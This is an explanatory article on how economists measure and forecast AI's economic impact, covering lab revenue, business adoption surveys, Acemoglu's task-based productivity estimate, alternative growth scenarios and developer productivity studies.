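# Economists on AI revenue, business adoption and forecasts of transformative growth

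## What AI revenue, adoption, productivity and growth each measure

Economists track the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on the economy through AI companies' revenue, the number of firms that use AI, workers' output per hour, and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces. These measures can diverge, as they have in 2026.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Almost no companies of their size have grown that fast. The wider economy appears to be changing much less. In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted US industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Output per hour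 had grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups had stayed fairly steady. Experiments on single tasks find clear gains from AI tools, but so far those gains seem to have had little effect on the national figures.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts, which differ widely. The bank Goldman Sachs (2023) expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade, once businesses had widely adopted it. The consultancy McKinsey (2023) estimated 0.1 to 0.6 points, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated 0.07 points in 2024. That same year, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which machines can do all work within twenty years, and found that output grew by about 18% a year. A model from the research group Epoch AI gives 30%.

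Compounding makes the distance plainer. After ten years Acemoglu's figure leaves an economy 0.7% larger than it would otherwise have been, and Goldman's leaves it about 16% larger. Growth of 18% a year would make it five times its present size. A government that borrows against a boom that never comes risks a debt crisis, and one that plans for ordinary growth may meet mass job losses with an unemployment system built for something milder. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the extremes near a quadrillion dollars by 2035. (That has to be a running total: even 30% growth would bring yearly US output to little more than $400 trillion by then.)

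These figures are not all directly comparable. Some are for productivity and others for GDP. Goldman's 1.5 points are added to ordinary growth, while Korinek and Suh's 18% is the whole growth rate, in a scenario they did not present as a prediction. Ege Erdil, lead author on the Epoch model, has said he does not personally expect 30% over the next ten years.

### The measures

Revenue is what customers pay a company over some period. The AI labs, the companies that train the leading models, often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adds its monthly subscription fees times 12. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that figure for the end of October 2026, citing the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic's revenue for the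 three months to September was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion over a year. The run rate is higher because it covers a later month at a company that was growing fast, and it would greatly overstate later revenue if usage then fell. Neither number measures profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter.

The labs also count revenue differently. According to You and Bye, OpenAI books only its own share of a sale made through a cloud platform, while Anthropic books the full price, so the labs' combined revenue mixes two standards.

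Adoption is the share of firms or workers that use AI at all. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used it in the past two weeks. A firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or software runs its whole call centre. Soto and colleagues point out that the headline figure doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI, and that other surveys suggest use is shallow even where adoption is broad.

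A measurable return is a change in profit or costs that a firm can attribute to an AI project. A firm can benefit from AI without a measurable return. If its orders, prices and staffing all changed in the year it adopted AI, managers may see costs fall but be unable to tell how much of the fall AI caused.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it rises when the same inputs yield more. If a firm buys every worker a second computer, labour productivity may go up while TFP stays where it was, because the extra output came from extra capital. Economists write the link like this:

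growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked)

With a capital share of one third, 3% more capital per hour raises labour productivity by 1% and TFP by nothing.

A forecast sounds bigger when it is stated as labour productivity growth rather than total factor productivity (TFP) growth. OECD economists expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, which Cunningham's summary gives as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Goldman forecasts labour productivity and Acemoglu forecasts TFP, but this explains only a small part of the gap between them. At the OECD's ratio, Acemoglu's 0.07 points would become roughly 0.1.

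GDP growth is approximately the growth of labour productivity plus the growth of hours worked, so a country whose workforce is shrinking can have rising productivity and flat GDP. Transformative growth is annual GDP growth of 10% or more caused by AI, though writers use different thresholds. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, compared with thirty-five years at 2%.

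### One purchase, followed through the books

A hypothetical firm employs 100 workers at $100,000 each, sells $20 million of services a year and spends $5 million on supplies. It then pays an AI lab $1 million a year for software that does the work of 30 workers, which saves $3 million in labour. Its sales stay the same.

| $ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | 20 | 20 |
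| Supplies | 5 | 5 |
| AI services | 0 | 1 |
| Wages | 10 | 7 |
| Firm's profit | 5 | 7 |
| Firm's value added (wages plus profit) | 15 | 14 |
| Value added at the lab and its suppliers | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to GDP | 15 | 15 |

The lab records $1 million of revenue over the year, as the firm uses the service. After the first 28 days, it has earned about $77,000 from this customer but can already count the full $1 million in its run rate. The lab passes much of the money on to the companies that rent it computing power, but if they and the lab are all in the same country, the full $1 million becomes wages or profit there.

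The firm will be $2 million better off, but only once its wage bill falls, which may take a year or more if managers wait for people to leave instead of dismissing them. Until then the firm pays for both the software and the 30 workers, and its profit is $1 million lower than before. So the lab can receive revenue well before the customer gains anything, and if the software disappoints, the customer may not gain at all.

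GDP has not changed, because the firm's wages fell by $3 million while its profit rose by $2 million and the lab and its suppliers received the other $1 million. GDP rises only if somebody produces more. The 30 workers might find other jobs and produce $3 million of other things, or the firm might keep them and sell $3 million more of its own services. GDP then rises by $3 million, or by $2 million if the lab's engineers and chips would otherwise have produced $1 million of something else. If the firm instead passes its $2 million on to customers through lower prices, they have $2 million more to spend on other goods, but GDP still rises only if someone makes those goods.

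If the 30 people stay unemployed, GDP stays flat but total hours fall, so labour productivity rises.

### How national accounts treat AI spending

The firm's million doesn't count toward the total because statisticians subtract intermediate inputs, meaning whatever a business buys and uses up in production. The price of a loaf of bread already includes the price of the flour, so counting both would count the flour twice.

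In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP, describe a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. This contributes $100 to GDP, whether measured by value added ($75 at the software company and $25 at the AI provider), final spending ($100 on the program) or incomes ($75 in pay and $25 in profit). According to the paper, any time the code generator saved should raise the software company's profit, but nobody can separate that gain from the rest of the profit.

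How GDP counts spending on AI depends on who buys and how long the purchase lasts. A program that a firm will use for years counts as investment and enters GDP in full. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe the other cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. A person's own ChatGPT subscription counts directly as household consumption, but a subscription that a car maker buys for its staff is an intermediate input and is not counted directly. A lab that rents computers to train a new model is investing in research, and a foreign firm that rents an American data centre adds to US exports.

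Nobody has data on how AI services are split between final buyers and businesses that use them to produce other goods and services. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that a large share went to final buyers, because few firms outside the AI industry had yet adopted the technology. That assumption looks weaker now. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more rose from about 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and most customers of that size are presumably businesses.

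Building AI infrastructure also adds to GDP, whether or not AI raises productivity. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment, excluding imported equipment, accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Official figures may miss part of AI's contribution. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion (0.7% of GDP) to the US economy since 2022, of which official statistics had captured $45 billion. One possible reason, raised by Carpinelli and colleagues, is that statistical agencies sometimes treat AI servers as inputs used up in production rather than as long-lived equipment.

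The US economic accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers have to infer its effects. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels found that AI raised productivity in their main model. The result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Free use shows up even less in the data. GDP records what people pay, not how well off they are, which economists call welfare. If someone would pay $100 a month for a chatbot but pays only $20, consumption includes the $20 and the other $80 of benefit is not recorded. If the chatbot is free, none of the benefit is recorded. GDP can even fall. A tenant who gets a usable letter from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 for one is better off, but recorded spending is $200 lower. Search engines created the same measurement problem years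 ago.

Improvements in quality are even harder to record. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) puts the yearly rise in AI output, adjusted for quality, at more than 2,000%, far above the rise in spending. Statisticians adjust the prices of computers and cars for better features, and could try the same with AI. Adjusting the prices of consumer subscriptions would raise measured growth, but adjusting the prices of services that firms buy as inputs would mostly shift growth from the customer's industry to the lab's without changing the total.

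### When AI can do it, and when the economy changes

People who forecast "transformative AI" may be predicting when AI will reach some capability, such as doing any job that a person can do at a computer, or when the economy will change, such as when GDP growth will pass 10%. Someone who expects the capability in 2028 and the growth in 2045 has short timelines by the first definition and long ones by the second.

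According to Soto and colleagues, technologies with many uses usually get better and cheaper first, then firms invest in them and adopt them, and national productivity rises only later. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses, took about forty years for electricity and twenty for computers, according to AI Frontiers. AI might spread faster, since it can do some of its own installation work.

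The published forecasts differ widely partly because they start from different assumptions about what AI can do. Korinek and Suh assume full automation within twenty years and work out what growth would follow. Acemoglu starts from the tasks that AI could already do or speed up, and estimates how many of those tasks firms will profitably hand over to AI within ten years. Someone who doubts that full automation will come could still accept both results.

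In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separately about AI capability and economic growth. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capability by 2030 and told respondents that real-world use might lag behind. In the moderate case, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5%, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term projections. Even when told to assume rapid progress, economists expected growth to be only about 3.5% by 2050, which is far below transformative growth.

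Respondents disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues contrast this with Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of dispute. Their small panel included 69 economists, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The answers are already somewhat old, because the survey closed at the end of February 2026, before most of that year's growth in lab revenue.

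## How Acemoglu reaches a gain of 0.66% in ten years

Acemoglu's forecast is near the bottom of the published range. It is the product of four numbers, so anyone can recompute it by hand. Three of the numbers are based on studies from 2023 and 2024, before firms had much experience with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a set of tasks that together produce one final good. People or capital (machines and software) do each task, whichever is cheaper. In this task-based model, AI can raise productivity in four ways: it can take over a task from people, such as sorting invoices; help people do a task faster or better; improve work that machines already do; or make new tasks possible. Acemoglu counts only the first two. He leaves out the third because generative AI affects different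 tasks from those machines already do, and he discusses new tasks separately.

To get from single tasks to the whole economy he uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

TFP gain = affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of all costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. More impressive software would raise TFP further only if it saved more. The theorem assumes that markets work well enough for prices to reflect what each activity is worth, and that the change is small enough to leave spending shares roughly unchanged.

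### The arithmetic

An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up, whether or not using it would be profitable. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4 to help estimate how much of the work in each occupation AI could do. Acemoglu weighted the occupations by their share of US wages and found that 20% of labour tasks were exposed.

Automating many of the exposed tasks would cost a firm more than it would save. Acemoglu estimates that AI can profitably do 23% of them, based on work by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on the costs of computer vision, software that interprets images. Exposed tasks make up 20% of all labour tasks, so the share AI can profitably do is 20% × 23%, or 4.6%.

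Acemoglu takes the saving on each task from two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals finished short writing assignments in 40% less time with ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. Acemoglu averages the two figures to get 27%. This saving applies only to labour, which makes up 53.5% of costs, so the total cost of an affected task falls by 14.4%.

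0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years, or about 0.064% a year. When Acemoglu includes an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues that found larger gains, and allows for cheaper chips, the ten-year estimate rises only to about 0.9%.

Acemoglu then argues that 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because there is a clear measure of success. In harder tasks, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, the right answer depends on context, and AI mostly has to learn by imitating people. He assumes that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that the hard ones gain a quarter as much, though he calls these assumptions speculative. The average gain is then 0.73 + (0.27 × 0.25), or about 80%, of what it was, which lowers the TFP figure to 0.53%.

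GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes it worth buying more equipment. If capital grows in proportion to TFP, GDP is 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years. If firms invest as they did in earlier waves of automation, the upper figure is about 1.56%. People don't gain the whole difference, because some consumption has to be given up to pay for the investment. With the discount for hard tasks, the GDP gain is at most 0.90%.

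Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April 2024 draft, gives 0.71% and 0.55% where the published paper has 0.66% and 0.53%.

### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the formula in 2024 and got 6.8%, about ten times Acemoglu's answer. The MIT Stone Center, a research centre at Acemoglu's university, lists both sets of inputs in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, beside those from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). The last three columns below are the scenarios from Korinek, Jones and colleagues.

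| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Years | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

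(Korinek and colleagues state cost savings in logarithms. Converted to percentages, as here, their columns don't multiply out exactly.)

Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic than Acemoglu mostly because they expect AI to affect more work. If Acemoglu used their 60% for the share of work exposed to AI and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise to 2.0%. Using only their figure for profitable tasks would raise it to 1.4%, and using only their cost saving would raise it to 1.0%.

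If AI did all the work in Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks for free, his formula would give a gain of 2.5% over ten years. If it did every exposed task (about a fifth of labour tasks) for free, the gain would be 10.7%, or about one percentage point a year. Anyone who expects much more has to believe that AI will reach well beyond those tasks, or that it will do something the formula leaves out.

The modest scenario uses inputs close to Acemoglu's. The extreme one has two and a half times as many affected tasks, three times the share of those tasks where firms use AI, and a little over twice the cost saving (2.7 times in the paper's logarithms). Together these make the TFP gain about twenty times as large. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, AI in the extreme scenario would be more productive than people at the vast majority of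 knowledge work and would do nearly all of that work on its own, and knowledge workers would get essentially no new tasks. Anthropic adds that the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32.4% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the economy is by then growing 15% a year, above the 10% threshold for transformative growth. Workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people in office and professional occupations is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which they say are not predictions.

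Anthropic, which sells AI, published both the paper and the interactive version. That is a reason to be careful about its choice of scenarios, but less so about the arithmetic, which others can rerun. Acemoglu and other economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

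Current statistics won't show which scenario is correct, because almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects so far are consistent with both a modest scenario and the first years of an extreme one.

### Whether the inputs are out of date

The version of ChatGPT that Noy and Zhang tested answered one request at a time, and the assistant that Brynjolfsson studied suggested replies for human workers to send. Neither worked through long jobs as AI agents do in 2026, so the 27% is probably too low for the best current systems.

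*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to update Acemoglu's estimate. Its experiments cover consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and it projects that better models will keep cutting the time a task takes by 8% a year. It then multiplies a 19.9% share of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, which gives a gain of about 20% in ten years.

That result is much too high because Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour saves about 64% of the time on each task, and with 64% the product is 7.2%. The calculation also leaves out the share of tasks that are worth handing over. With Acemoglu's 23% for that share, the answer is about 1.7%. Newer models therefore raise his estimate about two and a half times, but from a very low base.

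The 23% looks like the weakest input because it is based on the cost of image recognition. A firm that wants software to inspect its products may need cameras and a system built for its own production line, and it has to recover that cost from one narrow use. The same firm can rent a language model by the month and use it for letters, contracts and code, which suggests that AI can profitably do more than 23% of exposed office work. But somebody still has to connect the model to the firm's records, check its work and answer for its mistakes, and an experiment on a single task leaves out most of those costs. Later surveys of firms are better evidence of how much work AI can profitably do.

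Acemoglu notes that the exposure estimates behind the 20% figure already allow for expected improvements in AI, including software built on top of language models. The figure is therefore less outdated than its date suggests, but the estimates are still a judgement from the GPT-4 period about what later systems would be able to do.

### Large gains and bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Acemoglu's inputs describe a small change, so he can use it safely. It is less clear whether people who assume larger changes can use it too.

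If AI did all the exposed tasks for free, it would save 10.7% of costs. The freed resources could produce about 12% more output with the same mix of tasks. But the economy would use far more of the free tasks, so the gain would depend on how well they can substitute for other tasks, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, output would grow without limit as the cost of the exposed tasks approached zero.

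Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes tasks complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the others. An architect's software can turn out ten times as many designs, but the number of houses still depends on builders. Under their production function, with labour and capital free to move, output in this example would rise by at most about 25%, however good AI became at those tasks. The other tasks would limit output and take up a growing share of spending. Published estimates of the elasticity fall both below and above 1.

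In 2019, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to large changes. They found that when activities are complements, the simple formula understates the harm from a productivity loss in one of them and overstates the benefit of an equally large gain.

But the correction is small for these forecasts. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the logarithmic inputs gives 14.4%, according to the MIT Stone Center, and the full model with its bottlenecks gives 13.4%. In the substantial scenario, the figures are 3.24% and 3.1%. So the theorem explains little of the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and the optimists'. Bottlenecks would matter more if AI became far cheaper than people at a large share of all work while physical work stayed the same. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

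### New tasks and faster science

The formula counts gains only from activities that already exist. A similar calculation for the internet in 1990 would have included savings on postage but left out search engines.

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more than automation does, but he doubts that all of them would be worth having, citing deepfakes, misleading advertisements and AI-powered cyberattacks. To estimate the scale roughly, he uses a study of Instagram and TikTok by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Its subjects would pay to use the platforms as long as others did, but would have preferred that nobody used them. By his reading, each user brings in about $53 a month in revenue and causes a loss of about $19. He applies this to AI in an example where GDP rises by 2% while people end up 0.72% worse off. He calls the attempt very speculative, and it depends heavily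 on treating social media as a guide to what AI will be used for.

He discusses faster science much more briefly. He mentions the protein structures and new crystals that Google DeepMind's systems had predicted, then sets the subject aside because large-scale advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". This premise has held up the worst of all his premises. By late 2026, less than three years into the ten-year period, AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

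A proof or other discovery raises TFP only when it changes how firms produce things, however. A new drug still needs trials, and a new material still needs a factory. Korinek and colleagues do include research in their model, and it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. Physical work, such as running experiments, slows research even when AI does the thinking. A one-time increase in research effort also slowly raises the stock of ideas, without permanently raising its growth rate.

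They call this estimate a likely lower bound because the model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. If AI improves AI, each advance could speed up the next one. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, warned that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. More than one reviewer told Anthropic that the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. The research premise could therefore be badly wrong about what AI can discover with little effect on a forecast for 2034, unless that feedback is strong and physical work doesn't slow it down.

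### Acemoglu's view in 2026

Acemoglu has not raised his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, a June interview for Fortune, gives Acemoglu's forecast as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. These figures closely match those from 2024, including the draft's 0.55%, so they look like the old calculation repeated and don't show that he redid it for AI agents and got the same answer.

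His replies to critics are mainly about how much work firms will hand over to AI. In April he said that widespread automation would not come in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In May he argued in an interview with MIT Technology Review that many jobs will survive AI if agents can't move fluidly between tasks (reprinted by CuencaHighLife as *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*). This is a serious objection to counting tasks one by one. An agent that does eight of a clerk's ten tasks may save much less than 80% of the clerk's wages if someone still has to be there for the other two.

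Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that automation pays only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people, and that large gains are possible but "not as easy as sometimes it's presumed". AI that lets workers do things they could not do before would change his forecast. His example was podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. In MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, he calls it "a losing proposition" to market agents as replacements for people.

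Acemoglu thinks the biggest gains would come from new tasks, which his formula omits, and that the industry is mostly building something else. His low estimate therefore partly reflects his criticism of the direction of AI development. That criticism also explains why he signed the July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now". In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith quotes him as agreeing above all with its call to steer AI towards complementing people, though Smith considers steering a bad policy idea.

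In October the economist Joshua Gans answered a series of questions that Acemoglu had posted online, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints both sides. Acemoglu grants that current models have impressive capabilities and calls AI "potentially very important and transformative". But he suspects that the labs are producing "distorted intelligence", systems that malfunction more often as people demand more of them, and he would confine AI to safe uses. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that confining AI in this way would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organisations.

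Their argument is about safety, but it is also relevant to the 23%. A firm that can't trust an agent has to pay someone to check its work, and that cost can make handing over a task unprofitable even when the agent usually gets it right.

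## What firms and experiments show about returns from AI

Acemoglu's estimate depends on how much work firms can profitably hand to AI, and researchers have since asked firms what they get from it. The best-known result is from *The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), which reports that 95% of organisations get no return. The report comes from MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another.

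The NANDA report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a Fortune article that helped spread the figure, gives different counts: 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. It names the lead author as Aditya Challapally, a research contributor to NANDA.

### What the 95% counts

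The 95% figure covers task-specific tools, which a firm builds or buys for one kind of work, such as reviewing contracts. It excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did much better.

| Share of organisations | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 60% | over 80% (some of these ran pilots) |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | no separate figure |
| Put them into use | 5% | nearly 40% |

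The 95% includes the 40% of organisations that never evaluated a task-specific tool and another 40% that evaluated one but didn't pilot it. Among those that ran a pilot, 75% failed to get a tool into regular use, which is still a high rate.

The study counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained gain in productivity or profit, and nobody checked the accounts. A firm could therefore count as a success without earning any more money, or as a failure despite a small but real gain. The study calls these figures "directionally accurate" and warns that organisations may have defined success differently. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it means two or three of them. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

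Estrada's headline says 95% of pilots "are failing", and the article describes the other 5% as achieving "rapid revenue acceleration", which is a much stricter test of success than the study's own.

A project with no measurable return yet has not necessarily failed. Large firms typically took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so many projects were too new to judge. Some benefits are also hard to value in money. A procurement executive at a drug company asked the interviewers how to quantify the value of a tool that helped the team work faster but didn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs.

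The 95% figure also leaves out employees' own use of AI. Only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. If someone uses a private account to draft a report in half the time, the firm may get more work done, but it has no AI project to attribute the gain to. The employee may also keep the time saved.

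MIT NANDA blames the failures on tools that don't remember or learn, and recommends agents that do. It had an interest in this explanation, and names its own project among the technologies that it says will determine which vendors succeed. It also warns firms that they are running out of time to choose. This is a good reason to distrust its advice, but less reason to distrust its count of tools in use.

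The report does support the narrower finding that, in the first half of 2025, few organisations in the sample were using a task-specific AI tool with a benefit that anyone there could identify, while chatbots were spreading quickly.

### Better surveys of firms

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, working with central banks to raise the response rate. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of the firms were using AI. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

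The 89% figure includes firms that don't use AI. If all of those firms reported no effect, about 84% of the firms that do use it also reported none. This is much stronger evidence than the 95% figure, and it also suggests that most firms using AI had seen little benefit so far.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. Those in the United States expected 2.25% over the three years. Acemoglu's forecast, converted to labour productivity, is roughly 0.1% a year, so the executives expect gains several times larger than he does, but still far below transformative growth. They know their own firms well but have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

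*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a much lower adoption rate from the Census Bureau, about 18% of US firms at the end of 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from firm size. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if an economy has 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 500, and 9 firms of each size use AI, the adoption rate is 18%, but those firms employ 83% of all workers. A survey that reaches more large firms, or gives them more weight, will therefore report a higher rate.

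The questions differ too. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the past two weeks, and whoever fills in the form may not know whether colleagues use AI through their own accounts. In another survey, conducted among workers themselves in November 2025, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. The Census Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so its newer and older figures are hard to compare. Before the change, the adoption rate it measured had risen by 68% in a year.

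Finance chiefs report larger gains than the executives in Yotzov's survey. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at US firms, who said on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also calculated productivity from the executives' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment. The calculated gains were smaller, at about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

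Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is probably because revenue arrives late and doesn't yet reflect better quality. The executives may also be overestimating. People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, as a 2025 experiment on programmers showed.

### What the experiments found

In both 2023 studies that Acemoglu used, on writing tasks and customer support, less skilled workers gained the most from AI. New support staff became 34% more productive, compared with an average gain of 14% to 15%, according to the review of earlier research in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

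The best evidence on later tools comes from programming. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a random subset of developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those using it completed 26% more tasks, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result with more experienced people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by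 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

This small study followed developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well, so it provides little evidence about the average programmer or AI in late 2026. Its more lasting lesson is that the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 new recruits, but neither result rules out zero effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours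 by hand, which are the jobs where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off.

As such trials began to fail, METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers for their estimates. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Part of that gap may come from tasks that AI speeds up but that have little value, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

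*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) offers the best evidence on AI agents so far. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds.

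| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, half the value that Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks, which implies a tighter bottleneck. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps had generally grown, though little in one. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not grown in any of the four.

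The comparison was not a randomised trial, and people may take up a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and also looked for differences between the groups before adoption. Neither check suggested a problem. A bigger limitation is that the data don't cover most software that companies write for internal use, which could be where much of the benefit goes.

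A smaller study suggests that agents add less for people who already use AI. According to *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), open-source projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent had 36% more commits a month. Projects that had already used AI coding tools gained about 3%, indistinguishable from zero. In the first group, automated checks also flagged 18% more possible faults in the code. If those need fixing later, the early figures overstate the gain.

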